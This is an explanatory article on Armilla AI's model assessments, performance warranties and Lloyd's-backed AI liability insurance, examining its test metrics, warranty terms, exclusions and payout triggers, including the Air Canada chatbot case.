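# Armilla AI's performance warranties and Lloyd's-backed AI liability insurance

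## How Armilla began by testing AI models, 2020–2024

Armilla AI is a Toronto company that sells protection against AI failures. It has two products. Armilla Guaranteed is a performance warranty, a promise that an AI product will meet stated measures such as accuracy, with compensation if it does not. Armilla Insured is AI liability insurance, which pays defence costs and damages when a third party claims against a company over a failure of its AI. Larger companies put up the money for both. Armilla AI's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* lists Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex as the insurers behind the liability policy, and Chaucer, Greenlight Re and Swiss Re as those behind the warranty.

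Armilla spent its first years testing other firms' AI models for accuracy, bias and reliability before moving into insurance. It now uses those tests to help decide what to insure, so the value of its warranty to a buyer depends partly on how good the tests are.

### Who carries the risk

An insurer collects premiums and in return pays for certain losses. It often passes part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers; Swiss Re is a large one. Armilla is a managing general agent (MGA) rather than an insurer or reinsurer. An MGA designs, prices and issues policies while insurers carry the risk.

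Much of Armilla's standing comes from its link to Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. Lloyd's *Coverholder Guide* (2021) describes how investors form syndicates, which accept the risks. A managing agent runs each syndicate and employs its underwriters, who judge risks and set their prices. Several syndicates often share one risk. The corporation that oversees the market is, in the guide's words, "not itself an insurer".

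A managing agent can also let an outside firm issue policies for its syndicate. Lloyd's calls such a firm a coverholder and, in *Coverholders*, treats the term as another name for an MGA. The contract between them, the binder, sets terms such as the kinds of risk the coverholder may accept, the limits of cover and the total premium it may write. According to *LLM1100*, a page in the manual of HMRC, the British tax authority, the coverholder acts as agent of the managing agent, not of the policyholder. Lloyd's says a coverholder will very rarely have authority to refuse a claim without referring it back.

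So a company that buys a Lloyd's policy through Armilla deals with Armilla, but it relies on the syndicates to pay.

### From model testing to Lloyd's

Armilla started in 2020 and announced itself in October 2021 with $1.5 million in funding. Borthwick (2021), in *Startup aims to make it easier to deploy trustworthy and responsible AI*, names three co-founders: Dan Adamson, then chief executive; Karthik Ramakrishnan, who came from the Canadian company Element AI; and Rahm Hafiz. Adamson and Hafiz had worked together at Outside IQ, which built AI for finance and insurance. Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning researcher who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, was an investor.

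Armilla AI's product at that stage was a software platform that, according to its launch announcement, ran more than 50 automated tests on a client's models. Ramakrishnan said the company had found problems such as hidden bias against new immigrants in credit data, and models that charged single women more for home insurance. Its first market was regulated businesses such as banks. Armilla then went through the American start-up accelerator Y Combinator, in the Winter 2022 batch according to Altss' directory entry *Armilla AI*.

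Armilla turned to insurance in 2023, when it joined the tenth cohort of the Lloyd's Lab, a ten-week programme for new insurance ideas. According to the Lloyd's profile *Armilla AI*, the company designed both a product warranty and a liability policy there, and secured further capacity from syndicates, meaning they agreed to carry more risk. Armilla therefore had a design for the liability policy about two years before launching it. An earlier version of the profile listed Armilla's status as an MGA as "planned".

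That same year the company was still selling tools to repair models. VentureBeat's *Armilla AI debuts AutoAlign, allowing enterprises to fine-tune their AI models* described a platform, priced from about $10,000 a year, for adjusting language models and filtering their output. A company that repairs a system and then insures it ends up judging its own repairs. Armilla split the two businesses in April 2024. Adamson left to run the new company, AutoAlign, as interim chief executive, and told VentureBeat, in *AutoAlign spins off from Armilla, launches AI security platform Sidecar*, that there was "actually an inherent conflict" in doing both. But AutoAlign said in its launch announcement that Adamson would stay involved with Armilla.

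Armilla had raised money for the warranty business shortly before. In February 2024 it announced a seed round, an early sale of shares to investors, led by Mistral Venture Partners. Reports of the round's size differ. The law firm Torys, in *Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding*, gives C$4.5 million. BetaKit's *Y Combinator and Yoshua Bengio-backed Armilla AI secures $6 million CAD* gives US$4.5 million, or C$6 million, and Insurtech Insights' *Armilla AI Raises US$4.5 Million Seed Funding Round to Mitigate AI Risks* gives the same US figure. The announcement from Armilla AI (2024) has "$4.5M" without a currency, which probably explains the discrepancy. The US figure looks more likely because BetaKit gives the amount in both currencies and reports a total of US$7 million raised to date, which would be harder to reach with a round of C$4.5 million.

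Later in 2024 Armilla became a Lloyd's coverholder. It says it was the first to deal solely in AI liability insurance, a claim Lloyd's repeats in its profile of the company. An applicant needs two sponsors, a Lloyd's broker and a managing agent. Chaucer, a specialty insurer and reinsurer, says it sponsored Armilla's application.

Chaucer has an unusually large part in this history. It invested in the seed round, backs the warranty and sponsored the application, and Insurance Journal reports that it leads the binder for the liability policy that followed in 2025. These roles are not improper, and an insurer that has worked with a start-up since the Lloyd's Lab should know its methods well. But an investor, a sponsor and an underwriter would normally judge a young company separately. Chaucer filled all three roles, and as a shareholder it also gains if Armilla grows.

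### How an assessment works

Armilla sells its testing under the name Armilla Verified, and a client can buy it with or without cover. Armilla AI's *Guarantee performance, accelerate sales* describes three stages: technical questions to the vendor, a written test plan, and the tests. It advertises more than 100 risk factors and completion in as little as one week.

Armilla first considers what the product is for, because that determines what to measure. For example, a tool that removes names from medical notes fails if it misses one, and a tool that screens job applicants fails if it favours one group. After choosing the measures, Armilla runs the model on test data and records the result as a baseline for judging later performance.

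Armilla tested SkyHive's software, which extracts skills from résumés, by running each résumé twice, once complete and once without details such as race, gender and age. It reported a 97.5% overlap between the two sets of skills, though an average of this kind could hide a cluster of changes in one small group. Armilla AI's *SkyHive's Applicant Screening Skills Models Now Verified* (2024) describes a separate bias audit that compared favourable outcomes across demographic groups.

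Armilla also corrupts inputs deliberately to test whether the model can handle messy real-world data. For SkyHive, it altered résumés and compared the skills the model found in them with the baseline list from the originals. One measure, intersection over union, divides the number of skills on both lists by the number on at least one. If the original résumé yields ten skills and the altered one yields nine of those plus a new one, the score is 9 divided by 11, or about 0.82. A second measure, Kendall's tau, compares the order of two lists and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

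Reviewers then look at the vendor's governance, meaning how it handles data, tests new versions and monitors the product after release. If the vendor wants a warranty, the parties also agree on thresholds that the product must keep meeting in use. If a model scores 95% at its assessment and the threshold is 85%, its score can fall 10 points without anyone owing the customer anything.

### Private AI: what "under 1%" means

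Armilla's best-documented assessment is of Private AI's model, which finds personal information in text so that a company can remove it. Both companies published accounts of the assessment in September 2024. According to Armilla AI's *Private AI's PII Redaction Model* (2024), the test data came from Private AI, external datasets and Armilla's own collection. Graciano (2024), writing for Private AI in *Independent Review Certifies Private AI's PII Identification Model as Secure and Reliable*, reports that the test set contained 109,000 words of text, including financial transactions, medical transcripts, Twitter posts, forum posts and correspondence.

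Armilla used three measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that are personal information, and it falls when the model removes harmless words. Recall is the share of the personal information in the text that the model finds. The third, which Armilla calls the primary metric, is the percentage of personal information that the model misses. Graciano reports that missed personal information came to less than 1% of total words.

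That result is a share of all words. Most words in most documents are not personal information, so the share will look small even for a mediocre model. One per cent of 109,000 is 1,090 words. How bad it would be to miss that many depends on how much personal information the text held, and neither firm's account includes that figure. The table shows some possibilities, counting word by word and taking the 1% ceiling as the actual result.

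| Personal information as a share of all words | Words of personal information in the test set | Share of personal information missed, if 1,090 words slip through |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,180 | 50% |
| 5% | 5,450 | 20% |
| 10% | 10,900 | 10% |
| 20% | 21,800 | 5% |

In a text where fewer than one word in a hundred was personal, a program that found nothing at all would pass.

Private AI's model may still be good, because "less than 1%" is a ceiling and the true figure may be far lower. If the model missed only 109 words, a tenth of the ceiling, the second row would fall from 20% to 2%. Armilla AI also describes the vendor's documents as rich in personal information, which suggests that the lower rows of the table are more likely to apply, and reports that the model missed very few direct identifiers such as email addresses and social security numbers. The measure is also useful to customers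 as a rough guide to how much personal information remains in a page after redaction. Recall would show how good the model is at its task, but neither account gives the figure Armilla measured.

The choice of measure could also affect a warranty. A model that always finds 90% of the personal information would miss 0.5% of all words in text where 5% of the words are personal, and 1.5% in text where 15% are. If the warranty allowed at most 1% of all words to be missed, the same model would meet the warranty for one customer and fail it for another.

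The other findings are harder to assess. Armilla compared results across names associated with different demographic groups and found no significant bias. It also introduced misspellings, changes of letter case, and scanning errors, and reported that performance fell in proportion to the damage to the text. Armilla treats this as a sign of exceptional resilience, but a proportional fall can be steep, and the account doesn't include the rate of decline.

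### Accend, and results without figures

Three months later Armilla published its assessment of Accend, whose software rates the business risk of companies for banks and fintech firms. Armilla AI's *Accend's Business Risk Evaluation System* (2024) reports that the system passed in every area, with high accuracy even when Armilla altered or removed parts of the input. The assessment gives no numbers and doesn't explain whose ratings counted as correct. It mentions "slight variation" in the classifications when Armilla ran the system several times, but doesn't say how often a company's category changed, an important detail for a bank deciding whether to accept a client.

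Accend needed to pass the assessment to make a sale. Its co-founder Joseph Zhou said that a large fintech had asked bidders for an independent audit and that Armilla met a tight timeline. The fintech may well have seen more than the public did. Armilla AI's *Solutions for AI assessment & risk transfer* promises each client a full internal report, including suggested fixes, and a separate public report for customers and partners. Outsiders mostly see the public report, so they can learn that a product passed but seldom by how much.

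### Can a tester with cover to sell be strict?

Even a full report would describe only one version of a model on one set of data. A one-week assessment cannot cover the vendor's later updates or customers' documents that differ from the test set. Any tester faces these limits, but Armilla also has a conflict of interest. The vendor hires Armilla to do the assessment, and Armilla presents the result as a way to shorten sales cycles. Armilla may also sell a warranty or policy after a model passes, so failing a model puts that income at risk.

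The British Standards Institution has warned that many groups selling AI audits also develop their own AI, which raises doubts about their independence and rigour, according to *UK AI audit standard aims to crack down on 'wild west' operators* (2025), a Financial Times report reprinted by Armilla AI. Armilla fitted that description until it spun off AutoAlign. Its head of AI policy, Philip Dawson, welcomed the institution's new standard for auditors.

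Armilla arguably has more reason than an ordinary auditor to judge models carefully. If a model fails a year after an ordinary auditor certifies it, the auditor may lose some reputation but usually no money. Armilla says insurers are responsible for fulfilling its warranty. Those insurers want weak models kept out, and Armilla needs them to keep providing capacity. As a coverholder, Armilla must also send its underwriters information about risks, premiums and claims, so they should notice a run of bad judgements.

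This argument seems right, but the pressure on Armilla is indirect. The insurers bear the losses, which affect Armilla only if the insurers react. They will react only if payouts for failures are large enough to notice. The size of those payouts depends on what the warranty covers, which in 2024 was mainly the licence fee. The pressure is also weakest early on, when there are few claims to learn from.

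Armilla also cites its experience. *About Armilla* reports more than 500 evaluations across regulated industries. This is the company's own figure, and it publicly names far fewer clients. The number of systems that failed would better show how strict the evaluations are than the total does.

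## The performance warranty, 2023–2025

Armilla launched its performance warranty, Armilla Guaranteed, on 28 September 2023, backed by Swiss Re, Chaucer and Greenlight Re, which took part through Syndicate 3456 at Lloyd's. According to Armilla (2023), a model that passed its assessment earned an "Armilla Verified" badge. If the model then missed its agreed performance measures, the buyer would get back the licence fee. VentureBeat, in *Armilla offers verification and warranties for enterprises using AI models*, pointed out that the warranty was not liability insurance.

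The announcement named one customer, BUDDI AI, whose software turns patient records into billing codes. BUDDI AI promised hospitals that it would code more than 70% of their charts automatically each month, at 95% accuracy. In a hospital with 10,000 charts a month, BUDDI AI could leave almost 3,000 to the staff and still keep its promise. If accuracy is measured by whole charts, the software could also miscode 350 of the other 7,000. The warranty would pay nothing for those 350, because it covers only performance below the promised level.

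### Who promises what, and who pays

In the version that brokers sold in 2024, Armilla guaranteed directly to the buyer that the vendor's model would perform as assessed. This guarantee was in addition to the vendor's own contract with the buyer. Armilla would handle claims and pay the buyer with the insurers' money.

Armilla's pages are inconsistent about whether Swiss Re still backs the warranty. *AI Warranties Gain Ground* (2025) and the company's product overview both list Swiss Re, but *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* names only Chaucer and Greenlight Re. Armilla has also published two versions of the overview, one with three financial-strength ratings for the backers and one with two. Swiss Re may have left before Armilla finished updating its website, but none of these pages explains the difference.

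Vendors buy the warranty mainly to win customers who doubt their claims. A vendor could guarantee its own product, but then it would have to fund any refunds. Munich Re's *aiSure™*, a page about the German reinsurer's competing cover, describes such a guarantee as a liability on the vendor's balance sheet. The vendor's errors-and-omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers claims that a firm's service or technology was faulty, may not help. According to Armilla's *AI Insurance*, E&O policies often exclude promises about AI performance because they are liabilities the firm took on by contract. With a warranty, the vendor can make the promise and know the cost in advance.

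Armilla's customers say the warranty helps them sell. Ram Swaminathan, BUDDI AI's chief executive, said it sped up sales to hospitals. Patricia Thaine of Private AI said it sped up talks with large companies. Mohan Reddy of SkyHive said the certification and warranty made his firm more attractive to customers and fitted the priorities of the company that bought SkyHive. Armilla chose and published these endorsements, and none of them mentions a payout.

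### The terms in 2024

Armilla also needed brokers to sell the warranty. One80 Intermediaries (2024), a specialty insurance broker based in Boston, began offering it in May 2024. The following month, it produced its *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) and *Brokers' Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which give the most detailed public account of the terms. Both are summaries, and the term sheet states that terms may change, so a signed contract could differ.

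| Term | What the One80 documents list |
|---|---|
| Named insured | The purchaser of the AI model |
| Period | One year, renewable |
| Limit | The annual cost of the model |
| Deductible | None |
| Premium | 3% to 5% of the model subscription |
| Assessment fee | $10,000 to $20,000, charged once for a model however many clients buy it |
| Overall caps | $1 million per contract, $3 million per model, $3 million per client |

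For example, a subscription that costs $200,000 a year would have a limit of $200,000 and a premium of $6,000 to $10,000. If every failure cost the full limit, the premium would cover expected losses only if the yearly chance of failure were no higher than 3% to 5%, depending on the premium. Insurers must also pay commissions and staff out of the premium. If those costs took 40% of it, the break-even chance would fall to between 1.8% and 3%.

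Smaller payouts would let the premium cover a higher chance of failure. The warranty has a payout schedule, so the buyer may receive only part of the fee after a narrow miss. If the average payout were half the limit, the premium would cover a 6% to 10% chance of failure before expenses. Without the schedule or any claims data, it is hard to tell whether a premium of 3% to 5% was low or high. The product was less than a year old, so the insurers had little experience to base the price on.

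The assessment fee makes the warranty proportionally more expensive for a small vendor. With one customer paying $200,000, the fee and premium together come to between $16,000 and $30,000 in the first year, or 8% to 15% of the subscription. With ten such customers, the total is $70,000 to $120,000, or 3.5% to 6% of their subscriptions. The warranty therefore suits a vendor that sells one model to many companies.

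That is also the riskier case for the insurers, because one flaw can affect every customer using the same model at once. This probably explains the cap of $3 million per model. Full claims from fifteen customers with $200,000 contracts would reach the cap. Twenty such claims would total $4 million, and One80's summary includes no rule for sharing the shortfall.

For the buyer, the limit matters more than the premium, because the warranty protects against paying for a poor product but covers very little of the damage that the product does. If the $200,000 model makes a wrong decision that costs its user $2 million, the warranty pays at most $200,000. It may pay nothing, because one disastrous mistake can leave the model's average accuracy above the threshold.

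### Making a claim

A buyer who thinks the model has fallen short must first notify the vendor and give it time to repair the fault. An appendix to the contract sets the length of the repair period. If the repair fails, the buyer files a claim with Armilla, giving the dates of the failure and of the repair period, the data needed to reproduce the results, the results the buyer expected, and access to the version of the model in use. Armilla then checks the claim and pays the buyer.

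The One80 Intermediaries guide calls the payout "parametric", which means it depends on a measurement instead of the size of the buyer's loss. Parametric cover is usually simpler to claim on because nobody has to argue about how much the buyer lost. But the buyer still has to prove the measurement. The buyer may need the vendor's help to access the model, and the vendor has little reason to hurry. The buyer also needs correct answers to compare with the model's output. For example, a hospital claiming against a medical coding system might need its staff to recode a large sample of charts by hand.

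Armilla validates claims itself, even though a successful claim would often cast doubt on its assessment. The One80 summary mentions no outside referee.

### What the exclusions leave

The warranty doesn't pay if the buyer's input data is missing, inaccurate, incomplete or misleading compared with the data Armilla evaluated. It also excludes uses other than the assessed purpose and vendor changes that alter the model's performance. It doesn't cover outages, cyber-attacks, adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model), or faults caused by government action or by processing steps that Armilla didn't assess.

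Most of these exclusions are reasonable on their own. For example, Armilla can't sensibly guarantee a résumé screener that someone uses to approve loans. But two of them involve common reasons that models get worse. One is model drift, a decline in performance over time, often because the data have changed. If a lender's new applicants differ from those in the test data, their records may still be accurate and complete, so the warranty should arguably pay. An insurer could reply that the records are incomplete "relative to" the test data, and One80's wording allows that argument.

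Updates cause a similar problem. Software vendors change their products often, and many build them on larger companies' language models, which also change. The exclusion applies to modifications by the vendor, but it is unclear whether that includes a new version of the model released by the vendor's supplier.

The final statement in the One80 Intermediaries term sheet's list of exclusions could narrow the warranty much further. The coverage grant is a promise that the vendor's services "will perform in accordance with the performance and fairness metrics" in the assessment, but under the final exclusion statement Armilla is "only warranting the effectiveness and accuracy of the AI Verification Services", meaning its own tests.

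These are different promises. Suppose Armilla correctly measures a model's accuracy at 95%, but six months later the model scores 80% on similar data, below its threshold. Under the coverage grant, the buyer should receive a payout. Under the later clause, Armilla could argue that it owes nothing because its test was accurate at the time. Armilla seems more likely to have intended the broader reading, because it advertised a refund if the model underperformed "in production", and the claim procedure concerns the model's results rather than errors in the test. A buyer would still want the contract to make this clear.

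The clause may be narrow because of American insurance law. Selarnick and Hoffnagle (2025) explain in *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees* that a state regulator may treat a guarantee as insurance if it covers risks outside the control of the company offering it. The company would then need a licence. Armilla controls its tests but not the vendor's model, so a promise about the tests is easier to defend as an ordinary warranty.

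The two lawyers also advise companies to keep the limit close to the price of the product, as One80's terms did. They suggest including the cost in the product's price, since regulators pay more attention to separate fees, and avoiding features typical of insurance. But One80's term sheet has a separate premium, a deductible line and a "named insured". Selarnick and Hoffnagle consider the whole area legally uncertain, with no precedents on AI guarantees.

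### MKIII and the CLIP

In November 2025 Armilla announced a warranty that went beyond refunding a fee. The customer was MKIII, an American company whose model predicts which borrowers will default. MKIII sells mainly to credit unions, which are member-owned lenders. According to Armilla (2025), the model uses more than 4,000 variables for each borrower and draws on more than 5 million past loans. If its accuracy falls below a threshold that Armilla has verified, the warranty pays compensation for "verified losses".

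A bad loan can cost a lender far more than the software that approved it, so this promise could be worth much more than a refund. Its value depends on the threshold and the limit, and Armilla disclosed neither in its announcement. Armilla also reported no payouts there, which is unsurprising for a new warranty on loans that may take years to go bad.

Armilla AI describes MKIII's warranty as "insured through Armilla's CLIP". In insurance, CLIP normally stands for contractual liability insurance policy, which covers a business for promises it makes in its contracts. IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works, gives the example of a car dealer that sells a repair contract. When the customer's engine fails, the dealer pays $2,000 for the repair and the insurer reimburses it. If Armilla's CLIP works this way, MKIII makes the promise to lenders and is the insured. In One80's terms, by contrast,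 the buyer was the insured and claimed from Armilla.

The difference could matter if MKIII went bankrupt. IRMI notes that most American states require repair contracts to include "cut-through" wording, which lets a customer claim directly from the insurer, usually when the seller can't pay. Those rules protect people who buy service contracts for goods such as cars and laptops. A credit union can't assume that it has the same right, and Armilla's public description of the CLIP doesn't mention one. MKIII had only 11 employees when the Financial Times reported on it, according to Lucas, in *AI makes mistakes?*

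Lucas also describes the payout trigger more precisely than Armilla's announcement does. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, told the Financial Times that the insurance pays if borrowers default more often than the model predicted and the cause is "excess errors" by the model. It does not cover defaults caused by a recession or a rise in interest rates.

Separating the model's errors from the effects of the economy is difficult. Suppose the model predicts 30 defaults among 1,000 loans and 50 borrowers default. If defaults on similar loans elsewhere rose by a third over the same period, the economy would account for about 10 of the 20 extra defaults and the model for the other 10. A different set of comparison loans would change this split and the payout. The public accounts don't describe how the insurers make this calculation. Munich Re, which also insures MKIII's model, includes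 "shifts in borrower behavior" in its cover, but borrowers often change their behaviour because the economy has changed.

Munich Re's involvement makes it hard to judge Armilla's share of the business. Munich Re's *Case Study*, from August 2025, presents a Munich Re policy as the backing for the model's performance. So does PR Newswire's *Instnt and MarkIII Launch Industry's First "Double-Indemnity" Solution* (2026), a February press release that doesn't mention Armilla. MKIII was already connecting lenders with insurers a year before Armilla's announcement, when USALLIANCE Financial (2024), a credit union in New York State, described such an arrangement.

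The figures for MKIII's size are therefore of little use in assessing Armilla. MeridianLink's *Mark III* reports more than 6,000 insured loans. Lucas writes that lenders paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions in cover, amounts too vague to calculate a price from. Neither account separates the part that Armilla arranged.

Lenders seem to have a stronger reason to buy this cover than the earlier customers had. MKIII's co-founder Bryan Adler told the Financial Times that "the main value is the capital relief". A lender must hold capital against loans that may fail, and Adler said the insurance had reduced the amount. The lender gets that benefit even if it never makes a claim.

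### Does a warranty show that a model is good?

Armilla calls its warranty a "credible, third-party-backed signal" of quality. The idea comes from ordinary product guarantees. A manufacturer that repairs its washing machines under guarantee loses money if they break often, so only a maker of reliable machines can afford a generous guarantee. Customers can therefore treat a generous guarantee as evidence that the machines are reliable.

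Insurance weakens that reasoning because the vendor no longer pays for failures. Suppose one model has a 1% yearly chance of failing, another has a 10% chance, and each failure costs $200,000. A vendor guaranteeing its own model would expect to lose $2,000 a year on the good one and $20,000 on the bad one. If both vendors could buy a warranty for $8,000, the vendor of the bad model would get the better bargain. The warranty signals quality only if Armilla and its insurers refuse to cover weak models or charge more to cover them.

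The prices in One80's term sheet don't vary enough to do this alone. At 5%, the highest rate, the warranty on the bad model would cost $10,000, half the model's expected losses. Armilla would have to rely mainly on refusing to cover bad models. It says it issues warranties only after a successful evaluation, which is the right policy, but it hasn't published how many models it turns away.

Even strict selection would not mean that every insured model is accurate. Michael von Gablenz of Munich Re told the Financial Times that his company is comfortable covering error rates "from very low to high", with the premium reflecting the difference. This makes sense because an insurer can easily set a premium for a model that is reliably wrong 20% of the time. A vendor could guarantee 75% accuracy for a model that usually scores 80% and rarely owe a refund. A buyer would learn much more from Armilla's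 own example of a guarantee, 92% accuracy for an underwriting model, if the buyer could see the figure and the test behind it.

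## The liability policy of April 2025 and its reception

Chaucer announced the liability policy on 22 April 2025, and Armilla announced it on 30 April. Chaucer, by then also a shareholder in Armilla, led the binder. According to Chaucer, only American companies could buy the policy, but it had "global territorial limits". The policy could pay if a customer in Canada or Germany sued a buyer in Ohio.

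The liability policy pays when a third party claims against the company using the AI, whereas the warranty pays when a model misses an agreed measure. If a lender's scoring model gets worse, for example, the lender could claim on a warranty, and if a rejected applicant then sues the lender, that claim would fall under the liability policy.

The policy also has a higher limit than the warranty. One80's terms had capped each warranty contract at $1 million. In *Insurance firms want to cash in on the AI boom*, an article for the Canadian news site The Logic, Hemmadi (2025) reported that the policy covers up to US$15 million, including the cost of investigations by regulators. Hemmadi named Axis Capital alongside Chaucer as a backer.

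Armilla (2025) presented the policy as an answer to "silent AI", the uncertainty that arises when an older policy neither names nor excludes losses caused by AI. Its policy was affirmative cover, meaning it names AI failures as insured. Armilla argued that E&O policies for technology often have low limits, leave liability with the user and don't extend to customised models. It also cited more than 150 American lawsuits over AI in five years. The figure doesn't measure how often companies lose or how many of the cases concern a model that performed badly.

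### One mistake is not enough

The Financial Times published the most precise account of what would trigger a payout on 11 May 2025, and Armilla reprinted it as *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025). The newspaper reported that the policy would cover an AI tool's mistake only if the insurer judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations. Armilla's example was a chatbot that gave correct information 95% of the time at first and 85% later. Ramakrishnan told the newspaper that Armilla first judges how likely a model is to get worse and will "then compensate if the models degrade".

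A fall of that size is easy to detect. If the insurer checks 100 answers, it would expect about 5 errors from a chatbot that is 95% accurate and about 15 from one that is 85% accurate. Smaller falls are harder to tell from bad luck, as the table shows.

| Accuracy now | Errors expected in 100 answers | Chance that an unchanged 95% chatbot makes at least that many |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 7 | 23% |
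| 90% | 10 | 3% |
| 85% | 15 | about 0.01% |

If the insurer finds 7 errors, it can't tell whether the chatbot has slipped to 93% or hasn't changed. A sample of 1,000 answers would mostly solve this, because the insurer would expect 50 errors if the chatbot hadn't changed and 70 if it had slipped to 93%, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. But someone would have to mark 1,000 answers, and the baseline would need a sample of similar size.

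The choice of questions could matter even more than the number. Suppose 3% of the questions to a shop's chatbot are about returns, and after an update the chatbot gets all of them wrong. Its overall accuracy falls only from 95% to about 92%, but its accuracy on returns falls to zero, and customers will complain about those answers. Ramakrishnan told Hemmadi that with an AI system "one error can cascade", as in this case, and an overall average is a poor way to detect such a failure.

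Averaging over time can also hide a failure. If accuracy drops to 85% for two weeks and someone then repairs the chatbot, its average for the year is 94.6%. A buyer would want the contract to specify a short measuring period and who does the measuring. According to the Financial Times, the insurer judges whether performance has declined. The insurer saves money if it finds no decline.

### The Air Canada test

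The Financial Times also asked how the policy would have applied to the best-known chatbot dispute. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that stated the opposite rule. Moffatt paid full fare, applied within days and got no refund, although an Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

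Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Armilla told the newspaper that its policy would have covered the loss from selling the tickets at the lower price if the chatbot "was found to have performed worse than expected". That condition is difficult to apply here because the tribunal received no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was. The law firm McMillan noted in *A Word of Caution* that the decision left unclear whether the chatbot used AI. An Air Canada spokesperson told the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, for *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, that the company had developed the chatbot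 before generative AI became available.

If the chatbot followed a fixed script, it probably gave everyone the same answer. If Armilla had tested it on bereavement fares at the start, the wrong answer would have been part of the baseline, and the chatbot would never have got worse. But if Air Canada had changed its fare rules later and forgotten to update the script, the chatbot would have become less accurate without changing at all. The same wrong answer to the same customer could therefore lead to a payout in the second case but not the first.

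Air Canada is a weak example for two other reasons. As a Canadian company, it could not have bought the policy on the terms Chaucer announced, although Hemmadi reported that Armilla was targeting businesses across North America. And C$812 is less than a typical commercial deductible. Hemmadi was more careful than most reporters, writing only that AI insurance could "in theory" have covered the airline's expenses.

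The larger problem is that the policy, as the Financial Times describes it, does not cover the errors that everyone expects. A chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a month with 95% accuracy gets 500 wrong. The insurers accepted that rate when they issued the policy, so if a customer harmed by one of those answers sued and won, the company would have to pay the damages itself.

If the same chatbot's accuracy falls to 85%, it makes 1,500 errors a month, about 500 of which would have happened without the decline. When a customer sues over an answer, usually nobody can tell whether the decline caused that error. The insurers could pay for every harmful error after the decline, for two-thirds of the damages, or only for errors the company can link to the cause of the decline. The public descriptions of the policy don't make clear which approach applies.

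Still, insurers have a good reason to pay only when performance declines. Before the launch, John Loeber, who works in insurance technology, asked in *Insurance for AI* why an insurer would be better at testing a company's AI than the company itself. If it isn't, the companies with the worst systems will be the keenest to buy, and the insurer will lose money on them. Paying only for a decline removes part of the advantage a company has from knowing its own system, because a company that hides a bad chatbot gets a low baseline and can't claim just because the chatbot is bad. The company also has a reason to reduce ordinary errors, since it still pays for them.

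### A broader description, and no public wording

Armilla's own announcement described a wider trigger, with examples that included an AI system's failure "to perform as intended" and "critical errors, hallucinations or inaccuracies leading to damages". One serious hallucination could meet that description. Moffatt's case would probably qualify whatever the chatbot's average accuracy, because the airline did not intend it to misstate the refund rules. Chaucer also listed hallucinations and model drift separately, which would be odd if the policy paid only for drift.

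The narrow account seems more likely to be right because it is more specific, it fits Ramakrishnan's quoted explanation, and Armilla reprinted the article without correcting it. The two accounts may be compatible if "as intended" means "as well as it did in our tests". What the insurers owe depends on the contract, and its full wording does not appear to be public.

Insurers generally don't publish their policies, so Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relied largely on public material when they compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. Armilla's liability policy covered 30 of the 55 threats in 2026 by this measure. They warned that marketing can differ from contract wording, and that a count based on the contracts would find substantially fewer covered threats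 across the market.

The difference between the two triggers matters most for legal costs. A company needs lawyers as soon as somebody sues, long before anyone has marked 1,000 chatbot answers. Michael Levine, an insurance lawyer at Hunton Andrews Kurth, told Law.com that under an ordinary general liability policy, the insurer must usually pay for the defence if the allegations merely raise the possibility of cover. The article appears on Armilla's site as *AI Risks Becoming More Evident* (2025). If Armilla's policy works the same way, the company gets help at once, but if the insurer must first find a decline, the company may have to pay its lawyers itself and try to recover the money later.

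A decline-based trigger could also weaken the company's defence in court. The company would want to argue that its chatbot worked properly, but to collect from its insurer it would need to show that the chatbot had got worse, and the person suing could use that evidence. Insurers can avoid this by, for instance, agreeing to pay defence costs based on the allegations alone, so a buyer should look for such a clause.

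### The case for buying it

Brokers at Lockton, which sells Armilla's products, made the most concrete argument for the policy. One of them, Preet Gill, told the Financial Times that a general policy covering up to $5 million might have a sublimit, or lower cap, of $25,000 for AI liabilities. A company with that policy that owed $1 million over an AI failure would have to find $975,000 elsewhere. Gill offered this as an illustration, and it doesn't show how common such sublimits were.

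The comparison also leaves out what triggers each policy. An E&O policy with a $25,000 AI sublimit would cover little of a large lawsuit, but it may pay for a single negligent mistake even if the system's performance has not declined. That sublimit would have more than covered a claim the size of Moffatt's. Armilla's policy is more valuable to a company that fears a large claim, or many claims at once, after its system's performance declines.

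The newspaper said that AI language models "learn" over time, and Logan Payne, also of Lockton, said that typical E&O policies would not normally cover losses from errors caused by this process. The newspaper's description is partly misleading, because most chatbots run on a fixed version of a language model, which doesn't learn from its conversations. Their performance can still change when the supplier releases a new version, when someone edits the documents they draw on, or when customers start asking different things, so the gap in cover that Payne described could be real.

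Tom Graham, head of partnership at Chaucer, said that the insurer would not cover systems it judged excessively prone to breakdown: "We will be selective, like any other insurance company." This is sensible, but the companies most worried about their AI may therefore be unable to buy the policy.

### What the lawyers thought

Two law firms independent of the sellers reviewed the launch, and both were positive with reservations. Lawyers at Hunton wrote in the National Law Review that the policy "may offer greater certainty for policyholders". They added that it should not affect a company's right to claim for AI losses under its existing cyber, technology or directors' policies, even if an insurer argues that the existence of AI insurance means older policies never covered AI.

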